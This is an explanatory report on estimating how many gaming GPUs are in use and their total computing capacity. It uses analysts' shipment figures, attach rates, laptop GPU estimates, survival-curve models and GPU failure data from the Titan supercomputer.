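# How to estimate the number of gaming GPUs in use and their computing capacity

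## What is being counted, and the formula for it

Gaming GPUs (graphics processing units) are the graphics chips in the desktop computers and laptops people use to play games. GPUs do many calculations in parallel, and they have also become the standard hardware for training and running AI models. Nobody counts the gaming GPUs in use, so estimates of their number and total computing speed rely on reports of how many cards suppliers ship, assumptions about how long the cards last, surveys of players and the specifications of the chips.

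One reason to estimate the computing capacity of gaming GPUs is that some AI practitioners use them, yet the main public tally of AI chips, kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, leaves them out.

### What a GPU is

A computer's main processor, the CPU, typically has 8 to 16 cores, each of which works through a complex task step by step. A GPU has thousands of smaller cores that all work at once (Sanderson, 2024). This design suits drawing 3D scenes, because the same short calculation has to run for millions of pixels. It also suits the neural networks behind modern AI, which rely heavily on matrix multiplication, the multiplying and summing of very large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated separately, so thousands of cores can share the work. The usual measure of speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition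 or multiplication.

Early graphics chips could run only a fixed series of drawing steps. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) traces how they became programmable. Makers first let game developers write short programs for the chip, and around 2004 laboratories began using such programs for scientific calculations. In 2006 Nvidia, now the dominant maker, introduced CUDA, which let programmers run ordinary C and C++ code on its GPUs. By 2009 teams at Stanford and New York University were training neural networks on GPUs and had cut experiments from weeks to days. Nvidia later added tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how these sit beside the ordinary 32-bit units. A single chip therefore has several speeds, depending on which units it uses.

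Gaming cards have tensor cores too. Games use them to fill in pixels and whole frames that the rest of the chip has not drawn, and according to Peddie they are the same units that run large language models. Datacenter chips differ mainly in having more memory and much faster links to other chips. A million gaming cards can therefore have the same total FLOP/s as a smaller number of datacenter chips but be much less capable when working together.

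A discrete GPU is a separate chip with its own memory. In a desktop it usually comes on a plug-in card, which market analysts call an add-in board (AIB), and in a laptop it sits on the main circuit board. An integrated GPU is small, sits inside the main processor and shares the computer's slower system memory.

Published figures often mix the two kinds. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, put shipments of "PC GPUs" in the third quarter of 2026 at 72.8 million, compared with about 61.4 million PC processors. There are more GPUs than processors because many machines, especially gaming laptops, have one of each kind. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, put desktop cards at only 11.2 million of the quarter's units.

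The gap is even wider for the number in use. *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecast 3 billion GPUs in use by 2029, while *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecast 183 million desktop cards by the same year. Using the larger number for desktop cards by mistake would overstate the count by a factor of 16.

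### Shipments, installed base and what is switched on

Shipments are a flow, the number of units that suppliers send out over a period, while the installed base is a stock, the number of units in use at a given date. The 11.2 million cards are one quarter's shipments, and calculating the installed base from them requires knowing how many older cards are still in use.

Even as a flow, the number measures shipments before the GPUs reach users. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) relays a warning from the hardware site 3D Center that Peddie's figures cover shipments to card manufacturers, who may be stockpiling, rather than sales in shops. Gartner (2026) likewise bases its statistics for whole PCs on shipments into sales channels.

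Peddie's firm, Jon Peddie Research, sells an installed-base figure in a $3,000 report. The figure comes from a forecasting model, not a count. The free summaries have given only forecasts, which change. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report* gave a forecast of 172 million desktop cards in use by 2028, and a quarter later the firm was forecasting the 183 million for 2029.

An estimate of gaming cards in use that starts from total shipments needs an explicit allowance for attrition, the loss of cards through failure, replacement, storage or disposal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit deduction for retired datacenter chips, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the stock's computing power. Shipments of desktop cards have not grown like this. They were 42 million in 2020, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Graphics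 Add-In Board Market Shows Double-Digit Growth Year to Year* (2021), and about 45 million in 2025. The old cohorts (a cohort is all the cards shipped in one year) are as large as the new ones, and some are larger. The same firm puts the peak at 116 million boards in 1998, hardly any of which can still be in use.

A card in use is also not a card that is running at this moment. Suppose that 50 million people each use their card for two hours a day. On average only about 4 million cards are then running, though more will be on in the evening. Public claims about gamers' hardware tend to blur this. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, put the machines of players of its game Fortnite at up to 30 gigawatts of computing power. As Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* points out, that is a total over the whole player base and does not describe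 concurrent use. (It is also a measure of electricity, from which FLOP/s do not follow directly.)

For anyone else to use a gaming GPU, the owner would have to agree, install software and leave the machine on, and the work would have to tolerate a home internet connection. Some AI training may come to tolerate it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that methods which need little communication between machines may let more actors train advanced models, though the front-runners will still benefit from vast numbers of GPUs. These conditions don't affect the installed base, which is the quantity to estimate first. It can then be multiplied by a further fraction to estimate running or available capacity.

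### The formula

The computing capacity of the installed base at a date T is

C(T) = Σ N(y, m) × S(T − y) × F(m)

where the sum runs over every year of shipment y and every model m. N is the number of units of that model shipped in that year. S is the survival function, the fraction of a cohort still in use after a given number of years. F is the speed of one unit in FLOP/s. Without F, the same sum gives the number of cards.

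Take two invented cohorts, one shipped several years ago and one shipped recently:

| | Shipped | Fraction in use | Cards in use | FLOP/s per card | Capacity in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older cards | 40 million | 50% | 20 million | 10 trillion | 0.2 × 10²¹ |
| Newer cards | 30 million | 100% | 30 million | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Both | 70 million | | 50 million | | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

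The older cards are 40% of those in use but supply only 14% of the capacity, so mistakes about old cards affect the count much more than the capacity. Ignoring attrition would give 70 million cards, which is 40% too many, but a capacity of 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is only 14% too high. The capacity depends far more on how many recent cards there are and how fast they run. Assuming that every card in use is as fast as the newer model would give a capacity of 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 43% too high.

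A less obvious mistake is to use overall averages. The 70 million cards shipped have an average speed of about 23 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying that by the 50 million still in use gives 1.14 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 18% too low. The cards no longer in use were the slow ones, so those that remain average 28 trillion FLOP/s. The formula therefore multiplies the number of cards in use by their speed within each cohort before adding the cohorts together.

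When only the count is needed and shipments are steady, the number of cards in use equals yearly shipments times the average life of a card. At about 45 million desktop cards a year, each extra year of average life adds 45 million cards to the count. Dividing a published count by yearly shipments gives the average life it implies. Peddie's 183 million desktop cards imply roughly four years at the 2025 shipment rate, while his 3 billion PC GPUs imply about ten years at the 2026 rate of some 290 million a year. Shipments in both markets vary too much for these lifetimes to be precise, but the gap is so wide that the two forecasts must assume quite different lifetimes, and it would be unwise to use either without knowing what Peddie assumed.

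*How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (AI Impacts, 2023) used a version of the formula that starts from money instead of units. For each year, it multiplied world spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s a dollar bought and by the fraction of chips still working, then added up the years. Its best guess for all GPUs was 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, with a range from 1.40 to 7.71 × 10²¹. The top of that range assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still exists, which is a generous assumption. The estimate is unusable for gaming GPUs because the spending also covers datacenter chips and apparently integrated graphics, and because the consulting firms behind the market figures keep their methods behind a paywall.

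### Where to draw the boundary

A sensible base case is to count the discrete GPUs in desktops and laptops that consumers use. This includes the cards of people who edit video and never play games, because the hardware is the same and no one could distinguish them from gamers using shipment reports. It excludes the chips in Epoch AI's tally, so the two totals can be added without double counting.

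Many estimates cover only desktop cards because add-in-board figures are the easiest to find. Leaving out laptops lowers the capacity by a smaller percentage than the count, because a laptop can supply and cool less power than a desktop and its GPU usually runs slower. Including integrated GPUs raises the count many times over but the capacity by far less, and it counts every gaming laptop with both an integrated and a discrete GPU twice.

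Workstation boards, which firms buy for design and engineering, are harder to separate from gaming cards because the chip may be identical. Nvidia uses the GB202 chip in both its RTX 5090 gaming card and its RTX Pro 6000 boards for workstations and servers, which have 96 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* reports that the professional version has about 10% more of the chip's processing blocks active. The base case leaves these boards out, and including them raises both totals. Jon Peddie Research notes that add-in boards also go into workstations, servers, rendering and mining farms, and scientific instruments, so an add-in-board series overcounts gamers' cards unless the estimator subtracts something for these uses.

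The same goes for gaming cards that a company has bought and mounted in server racks. Shipment figures include them because they were made as consumer products, but no consumer uses them. Counting them raises the estimate. Anyone totaling the world's computing capacity needs to decide explicitly where to count them, because a tally of consumers' gaming GPUs and a tally of AI chips could both leave them out. Epoch AI, for example, tracks flagship AI chips and rounds even Nvidia's L40, a lesser datacenter GPU, down to zero.

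Whether to count consoles and handhelds depends on the purpose of the estimate. The GPU in a PlayStation 5 shares a package with the main processor, so it is technically integrated, though it is far faster than the integrated graphics in an office laptop. Including consoles substantially raises both the count and the capacity, while handhelds add units but little speed each. The argument for leaving both out is that their makers control what software runs on them, so their capacity can hardly be used for anything but gaming. Including them is reasonable when measuring gaming as an industry, and Display Daily's *The Balance of Power in Gaming* (2018) has separate headings for consoles in use and for all gaming GPUs in use. The choice also affects any check against company accounts because, as PC Gamer points out, the "gaming" revenue of both Nvidia and AMD includes console chips.

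Some working cards sit unused in drawers. AI Impacts modelled the fraction of GPUs "still functional", which in effect counts them. The base case counts only cards in use, so its survival function has to fall faster than it would from breakage alone. Including unused cards raises the count more than the capacity, because people put away old cards and keep the new ones running. If half of the 20 million older cards missing from the example above were in drawers, adding that half back would raise the count by 20% and the capacity by 7%. These cards belong in an estimate of what people could bring into use, though someone would have to find them and a machine to put them in.

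## Counting the cards shipped from market analysts' reports

The first term in the formula is N, the number of cards shipped each year. Almost every published figure for desktop cards comes from Jon Peddie Research (JPR). JPR has tracked these cards every quarter since 1987, according to GraphicSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021* (2022). Hardware news sites repeat JPR's numbers, so the same total on two sites isn't independent confirmation.

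### How JPR counts

According to its *Add-in Board report*, Jon Peddie Research gets its unit figures from the suppliers of graphics processors and also surveys the companies that build the cards and the computers.

Some of the figures come from a model, which can be wrong. Peddie described one such error, from the fourth quarter of 2022, in *Intel’s Aurora dGPUs erroneously boosted GPU market share*. JPR had been estimating Intel's shipments by dividing the revenue of its graphics division by an average selling price. That quarter's revenue apparently included sales of more than 60,000 expensive processors for the Aurora supercomputer. Because JPR divided it by the price of an ordinary GPU, its estimate included GPUs that Intel had never shipped.

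Peddie put the error at about 0.5% of all discrete GPUs, but it was probably larger. JPR had at first shown Intel level with AMD, according to PC Gamer. After the correction, AMD had 9% of 13 million discrete GPUs and Intel had 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Intel Didn't Actually Sell More GPUs Than AMD*. That three-point gap is about 390,000 GPUs, so the model had probably counted each Aurora processor as several ordinary ones. Even so, the total was only about 3% too high.

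A revision in 2026 had a similar effect. PC Gamer reports that JPR added 400,000 cards to its estimate of AMD's shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025. This raised AMD's share from 5% to 8%, but the total for all makers rose by less than 4%. A few percent is therefore a fair margin of error for a quarterly total, though the figures for smaller makers are much less reliable.

The free press releases give the quarter's total card shipments, the number of desktop processors shipped, and growth rates. The $3,000 report adds a breakdown into five segments, regional shares, prices, memory sizes, and a chapter on datacenter boards. The segment breakdown is the most serious omission from the free version because it would help separate gaming cards from workstation boards and fast cards from slow ones.

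Gartner counts whole PCs rather than graphics cards, and TechInsights' *Commercial Refresh and Cost Pressures Shape Notebook PC Market in Q1 2026* (2026) counts laptops. Retail data give shares of sales to end buyers, but usually for only one country. Khan's *AMD & Intel GPU Market Share Starts Picking Up Pace* cites figures from the Korean firm Danawa that put Nvidia's share at about 84% in early 2025, while JPR put it at 92% of world shipments in the first quarter. Both could be right, because JPR also counts cards that PC makers install. None of these sources gives a world total of graphics cards to compare with JPR's.

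### What the card total includes

The number of discrete GPUs shipped lies between two totals in JPR's free releases. For the second quarter of 2026, *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (Peddie, 2026) reported 75.5 million PC GPUs, including integrated ones. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reported 12.5 million desktop cards, which excludes all laptops.

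The base case leaves out workstation boards, which made up about a tenth of the cards in JPR's breakdown for 2022–23. If that share still holds, about 4.5 million of the 44.8 million cards shipped in 2025 were workstation boards, leaving about 40 million other cards.

It is less clear whether the total includes datacenter boards. The current description of the paid report lists "desktop, workstation, and data center display and computing", while an older one from Jon Peddie Research lists "mobile and desktop computing". This suggests that the report covers datacenter boards, but its headline number may not include them. After the Aurora mistake, Peddie wrote that JPR had never counted AMD's or Intel's compute GPUs in its quarterly reports, but he didn't mention Nvidia, which matters most here.

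Growth rates can be used to partly test whether the card total includes datacenter boards. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, reported that datacenter boards rose by "an average of 145.5%" in the third quarter of 2025, while the card total rose by 2.8%, or about 330,000 cards. If the previous quarter's total had included 500,000 datacenter boards, that growth would have added about 730,000, so shipments of all other cards would have had to fall by about 400,000. This is possible, because Peddie thought that buyers worried about tariffs had moved purchases forward into the second quarter. But shipments of other cards would have had to fall again a year later, when Peddie reported datacenter boards up 29% and the card total down 9.9%.

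JPR probably reports datacenter boards separately and leaves them out of its headline total. If the total did include 500,000 of them a quarter, it would overstate shipments of other cards in 2025 by about 2 million, or 4–5%.

### Desktop cards shipped since 2017

| Year | Desktop cards shipped, millions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | more than 37.9 | Minimum only |
| 2018 | more than 37.9 | Minimum only |
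| 2019 | 38–40 | Derived |
| 2020 | 42 | Published, rounded |
| 2021 | 49.2 | Published; JPR also gave "over 50" |
| 2022 | 37.9 | Published; possibly 3 million too high |
| 2023 | 31 | Published, and matches the quarters |
| 2024 | 34.7 | Published, and matches the quarters |
| 2025 | 44.8 | Published; 44.3 before revision |
| 2026, first three quarters | 35.5 | Sum of the quarters; 35.1 if JPR revised the first |

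The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*, which compiled them from JPR's data. The article calls the 2022 total an all-time low, so the totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019 must have been higher.

Total shipments in 2019 can't have been much above 40 million cards. Tom's Hardware put AMD's shipments that year at around 10 million and Nvidia's below the 30.3 million it shipped in 2022.

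Growth rates can extend the series backwards, provided a published total confirms the result. Subtracting the last three quarters of 2021 from that year's total leaves 11.8 million cards for the first quarter. Computer Graphics World's *Graphic AIB Shipments Experience an Increase in Q1 2021* (2021) reports that shipments that quarter were 7.1% higher than in the previous quarter and 24.4% higher than in the first quarter of 2020. Dow's *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market* and Computer Graphics World's *COVID-19 & Games Drive AIB Market to New Heights* (2020) give the rates for late 2020. Working backwards gives 9.5, 10.1, 11.4 and 11.0 million cards for the four quarters of 2020, which add up to the published 42 million.

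Working further back with the rates in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Jon Peddie Research* gives about 29.6 million cards for the last three quarters of 2019, which leaves a reasonable 8 to 11 million for the first quarter. The same method gives 9.9 million for the third quarter of 2018, but one quarter isn't enough to estimate a year, so any totals for 2017 and 2018 are assumptions. A reasonable placeholder is 45 million for each year, roughly midway between the minimum and the 2021 total. An error in these two totals hardly affects the capacity.

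The 2022 total is uncertain because two estimates of first-quarter shipments disagree. AleksandarK, in *Graphics Add-in Board Market Continued its Correction in Q1 2023*, cited JPR's figure of 6.3 million cards for the first quarter of 2023, down 38.2% from a year earlier. That implies 10.2 million cards in the first quarter of 2022, but subtracting the other three quarters from the annual total gives about 13.5 million. If the lower figure is right, the industry shipped fewer than 35 million cards in 2022.

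From 2023 on, the quarterly figures agree with the annual totals. Quarterly shipments in 2023 were 6.3, 6.5, 8.9 and 9.5 million cards, and *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia* (2025) gives about 31 million for the year. In 2024 they were 8.7, 9.5, 8.1 and 8.4 million, which add up exactly to the 34.7 million reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (2026). This shows that the reporters added correctly, but it doesn't show whether JPR's quarterly estimates are right.

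JPR first reported that 11.8 million cards shipped in the first quarter of 2026, but then described the second quarter's 12.5 million as a 10% increase, which implies 11.4 million for the first. The difference is too small to matter much.

JPR's forecasts are no substitute for missing data. In December 2024, JPR expected shipments to shrink by 6.0% a year until 2028 (I-Connect007, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024), but they grew by 29% in 2025.

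### Testing the printed percentages

The attach rate is the number of graphics cards shipped divided by the number of desktop processors shipped in the same period. JPR usually publishes both numbers, so anyone can check the rate.

| Quarter | Cards, millions | Desktop processors, millions | Cards ÷ processors | Printed attach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 40% | 141% |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 63% | 162% |
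| Q4 2025 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 55% | 55% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | 15.7 | 75% | 76% |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 89% | 89% |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | 17.4 | 64% | |

Two of the printed rates are about 100 percentage points too high. The 162% appears in JPR's own release, so news sites didn't introduce the error. The extra 100 points may come from also counting the integrated GPU that most desktop processors contain. The next release confirms the lower number, because it gave 55% for the fourth quarter of 2025, "down -12.3% from last quarter", according to I-Connect007, which implies 63% for the third. Someone who used 162% to estimate cards from processor shipments would get 31 million cards for the quarter instead of 12 million.

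Even a correct attach rate is not the share of desktop computers that have a graphics card, because many people buy a card to upgrade a computer they already own. The rate also moves when processor shipments change. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, card shipments grew only slightly, but the rate rose from 55% to 89%, mostly because processor shipments fell by a third.

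JPR also revises the processor numbers heavily. Peddie (2025) reported 21.7 million desktop processors for the second quarter of 2025. Three months later JPR described 19.2 million as an increase of 3.9%, so it must have cut the earlier number to about 18.5 million.

Printed growth rates need the same check. Peddie gave the yearly growth for the first quarter of 2026 as both 28.3% and 8.3%. The first is correct, since shipments a year earlier were about 9.2 million, according to *Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5000 nudges AMD below 10 percent market share* (heise online, 2025). *Add-in board unit sales continue to slide in Q3* (Dow, 2022) gave a yearly fall of 31.9% for the third quarter of 2022, but shipments fell from 12.7 to 6.9 million, or 46%. It is safer to calculate the percentages from the unit numbers.

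### Adding laptops

The base case includes gaming laptops, so the total must include their discrete GPUs as well as desktop cards. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimated that AMD, Intel and Nvidia sold around 20 million discrete GPUs in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting 12.5 million desktop cards leaves about 7.5 million in laptops.

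The estimate relies on attach rates and Nvidia's market share, but the article doesn't show the arithmetic. Nvidia's PC graphics chips are nearly all discrete, so its share of all 75.5 million PC GPUs gives its discrete shipments. Adding an allowance for AMD's and Intel's discrete GPUs gives the total. If Nvidia makes about 92% of discrete GPUs, a total of 20 million means it shipped 18.4 million, or 24% of all PC GPUs.

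The article's web address contains a different number, 13.24 million. This is JPR's first-quarter count of desktop cards, 11.8 million, increased by 12.2%, the growth rate of all discrete GPUs, including those in laptops. An early draft seems to have mistakenly applied that rate to desktop cards alone. The result is too high for desktop cards and would leave fewer than a million laptops with a discrete GPU.

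The 20 million can be checked against JPR's overall attach rate, the ratio of all PC GPUs to all PC processors. At the reported rate of 120%, 75.5 million GPUs correspond to 62.9 million processors, a surplus of 12.6 million GPUs. This surplus would equal the number of discrete GPUs if every processor had an integrated GPU. Some processors have none, and a discrete GPU paired with one of them adds nothing to the surplus, so the true number of discrete GPUs is higher, sometimes much higher. *Q4’24 PC GPU shipments increased by 6.2% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025) gave 78 million GPUs and 72 million processors, a surplus of 6 million in a quarter when desktop cards alone came to 8.4 million. The check therefore rules out very low totals but can't confirm 20 million.

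TechPowerUp reported that 31.9% of PCs had a discrete GPU in the fourth quarter of 2019. Applying that share to the 62.9 million for the second quarter of 2026 gives 20.1 million. This fits suspiciously well, but it is weak evidence because the market has changed a lot since 2019. JPR's more recent forecast that discrete GPUs will reach a "penetration" of 12% is no better, because it gives 7.5 million for the same quarter, which is fewer than the desktop cards alone.

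Earlier quarters are more informative because JPR's data included the total for discrete GPUs. The FPS Review's *Desktop Graphics Card Sales Have Hit Their Lowest Point since 2005* reported about 6.9 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2022 and a similar number of laptop GPUs. For the following quarter, subtracting 7.3 million desktop cards from the corrected total of 13 million discrete GPUs leaves 5.7 million laptop GPUs.

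| Quarter | All discrete GPUs, millions | Desktop cards, millions | In laptops, millions | Laptops per desktop card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 14 | 6.9 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2022 | 13 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 17.5 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 |

The 2025 row divides the 20 million by the year's growth of 14.1%, so it isn't independent of the last row.

Desktop card shipments nearly doubled between late 2022 and 2026, while laptop GPU shipments stayed between about 6 and 7.5 million a quarter. Adding a fixed number of laptop GPUs each year is therefore better than multiplying desktop cards by a ratio. Using the 2022 ratio of one to one would add 45 million laptop GPUs in 2025, compared with about 25 million estimated from the quarterly numbers.

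Total laptop shipments also fit the lower number. If 20 million discrete GPUs shipped in the second quarter of 2026, then 17.8 million shipped in the first. Subtracting desktop cards leaves about 6 million in laptops, or 12% of the 51.4 million laptops that TechInsights counted. A second-quarter total of 25 million would raise that share to about 20%. That seems high, since TechInsights attributes much of the demand to businesses replacing their laptops, and few office laptops have a discrete GPU.

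A reasonable working estimate is 25 million laptop GPUs shipped a year, with a range of 20 to 30 million. The estimate is least reliable for 2020 and 2021, because both 2022 quarters in the table fall in a slump, and shipments during the preceding boom may have exceeded 30 million a year.

### Inventories and the 2026 supply squeeze

Because JPR counts GPUs before they reach users, shipments in a given year can be higher or lower than purchases. Sellers entered the last quarter of 2022 with too many old cards and were selling them off, according to Peddie's comments in Tom's Hardware. Shipments that year were therefore lower than purchases, and some of the cards people bought had shipped in 2021. The combined total of 87 million for the two years is more reliable than either year alone.

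The memory shortage of 2026 first raised graphics card shipments and then lowered them. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, describes how AI datacenters were absorbing a growing share of the world's memory production. Graphics cards and the computers around them also need memory, so the price of a complete upgrade rose. Peddie thinks that many gamers and system builders expected this and bought in late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Shipments rose to 12.5 million in the second quarter, even as prices climbed, and fell to 11.2 million in the third.

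Peddie contrasts this 9.9% fall with an average third-quarter rise of 13.6% over the previous ten years. An average rise would have brought shipments to about 14.2 million, 3 million more than the actual number, but this is a poor guide to what would have happened without the shortage because third-quarter changes vary widely. Shipments rose by 42.2% in the third quarter of 2019 and fell by 33.5% in the third quarter of 2022.

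Shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 totaled 35.5 million cards, 8% more than in the same quarters of 2025. JPR had predicted a fall of almost 10% for the year. For that to happen, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be only 4.8 million, fewer than in the slump of early 2023. If 10 to 12 million cards ship in the fourth quarter, the total for 2026 will be about 46 to 48 million.

Shipment figures need correcting for stockpiling but not for early purchases. A gamer who buys a card six months early also starts using it six months early, whereas a card that a manufacturer or shop is holding in case prices rise has no user yet. Gartner described the growth in PC shipments in the first quarter of 2026 as "artificially inflated" by this kind of stockpiling. Peddie reports that PC makers rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter and then kept them lean, which suggests that some of the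 surplus had cleared by the autumn.

There is no public figure for the number of unsold cards. The simplest correction is to assume that each card reaches its user one quarter after it ships, and to measure its lifetime from then. An estimate for the end of 2026 would then use shipments up to the third quarter, the latest that JPR has published. If another 3 million cards were still in warehouses, the estimate would be about 8% too high for the 2026 cohort, but much closer for the whole installed base.

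### Gaming cards in servers

JPR's total can't separate gamers' cards from those that companies mount in servers for AI or rendering, because the supplier often ships the chip before anyone has decided where the card will end up. Gaming cards use the same type of slot as many server boards. Their coolers are often too thick for several to fit side by side, and workshops in China have refitted cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 with slimmer ones for this purpose. (Cryptocurrency miners have also bought gaming cards in bulk.)

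Shipment data are only weak evidence of how many gaming cards companies buy for AI. Peddie reported that sales of high-end cards spiked in the second quarter of 2026 as prices rose, and suggested that consumers were hurrying to buy before prices rose further. Companies buying the same cards for AI would also cause such a spike.

Even a small number of cards in servers could matter for capacity, because companies mostly want the fastest models. If 3% of the cards shipped in a year went into servers, and each was four times as fast as the average of the rest, they would supply 11% of the computing capacity shipped that year. Counting them as consumer cards would overstate the number of consumer cards by 3% and their capacity by 12%.

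Subtracting 10% for workstation boards and 3% for servers from the 44.8 million cards shipped in 2025 leaves about 39 million consumer desktop cards. Adding 25 million laptops gives 64 million discrete GPUs for the year. The laptop figure is the largest source of uncertainty, and its range alone means the total could be anywhere from 59 to 69 million.

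## From cards shipped to cards still in use

Most of the graphics cards ever sold are no longer in use. Jon Peddie Research's *Add-in Board Shipments Climb in Q2 2023* (2023) put sales since the start of 2000 at more than 2.10 billion cards, but the firm's forecasts since late 2024 have put at most 193 million desktop cards in use. The sales figure may well be too high, because it implies that shipments averaged about 107 million a year from 2000 through 2016, close to the 1998 peak. Even if only half as many cards were sold, more than four in five would no longer be in use.

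### Three survival curves for one cohort

The survival function S(a) is 1 for new cards and falls towards 0 as their age a increases. Anyone making an estimate has to choose the shape of this curve.

The simplest method is a fixed cut-off, which assumes that every card stays in use until a certain age, say five years, and is then retired. The installed base is the sum of the last five years' shipments. Anyone can check this sum, but cards shipped in the same year do not all go out of use at once.

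A normal distribution spreads card lifetimes symmetrically around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The fraction of cards still in use at age a is S(a) = 1 − Φ((a − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, a built-in spreadsheet function. AI Impacts used this form.

Engineers often use the Weibull curve, S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)^k), to model the lifetimes of machine parts. The scale λ is the age by which 63% of the cohort is no longer in use, and the shape k sets how the rate of loss changes with age. With k = 1, the same percentage of the remaining cards leaves use every year. With k = 2, the rate of loss among the remaining cards rises in proportion to age, and the mean lifetime is 0.886 × λ.

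The table applies each form to a cohort of 40 million cards.

| Survival function | Mean life, years | Millions left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 5 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, σ = 1.5 | 5 | 36.4 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 5 | 30.1 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 4 | 25.7 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 10.9 |

The Weibull curve with k = 2 seems the most realistic for gaming cards. Some people replace their card with every new generation, while others use one until it breaks, so losses should start early and continue for a long time. The normal curve leaves almost no cards in use after nine years. The mean lifetime matters more than the choice of curve. Changing it from four to seven years more than triples the number of six-year-old cards still in use.

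The form of the survival curve also affects capacity, because it changes the average age of the cards in use. With steady shipments and a mean lifetime of five years, the cards in use average 2.5 years old under the fixed cut-off and 3.2 years old under the Weibull curve. If each year's cards were 20% faster than the previous year's, the Weibull curve would give about 7% less capacity for the same number of cards.

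Cards ship throughout the year, so at the end of December the current year's cards are on average about six months old. Using ages of 0, 1, 2 instead of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 is an easy mistake, and it adds half a year's shipments to the total. With a mean lifetime of five years, that is an error of 10%, or more than 20 million desktop cards.

### How cards leave use

A card goes out of use when it fails, when its owner replaces it and puts it in a drawer, or when someone scraps the card or the whole computer. Statisticians call these competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the others from being observed. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes each risk by its hazard, the rate at which units still working at a given age fail from that cause. The hazards add, so if the causes are independent, the fraction of cards still in use is the product of the fractions that would survive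 each cause alone.

Reliability has little effect on how many cards stay in use when owners replace cards that still work. If failures alone would leave 90% of a cohort of 40 million cards in use after six years, and replacement and scrapping alone would leave 36%, then together they would leave 32%, or about 13 million cards. If no card ever failed, about 14 million would remain.

Resale gives a card a new owner without taking it out of use, so it isn't on the list. If a gamer keeps a card for three years and sells it to someone who uses it for another three, its lifetime is six years. Using the time between upgrades as the lifetime would give three years and halve the estimate of the installed base. The same applies when a parent passes a card down to a child, or a cryptocurrency miner sells one to a gamer.

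Resale also means that a new purchase often leads someone other than the buyer to retire a card. For example, the buyer may sell a three-year-old card to someone who then stops using a seven-year-old one, so the stock loses the older, slower card. A survival function that depends only on age misses part of this effect. In a boom year, it adds all the new cards to the stock without retiring any extra old ones, even though some buyers are upgrading early, which causes old cards to be retired sooner.

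Someone may start using a stored old card again when a new one breaks or prices rise. The standard curves can't represent this, but the error is probably small, and it mostly involves slow cards.

Laptop GPUs need their own survival function. Owners usually can't replace the graphics chip, so it stays in use until they retire the laptop, which may be because of a broken screen or a worn-out battery.

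### What the Titan supercomputer shows about failure

The best data on how long GPUs last come from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from late 2012 to August 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* and found that reliability depended strongly on cooling.

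*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses data on the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the main processor. The remaining 15,099, or 78%, had no recorded failure. We know only that those GPUs lasted at least as long as they were observed, so a survival analysis is necessary. Averaging the ages of the failed units would ignore most of the GPUs, including the ones that lasted longest.

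AI Impacts seems to have made a mistake of this kind. It cited the Titan study as showing that datacenter GPUs "usually last around 3 years", and used that for its lower bound. Failures peaked at around 3.5 years, but most of the GPUs never failed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet were still working after three years. After six years, the fraction ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on their exact position.

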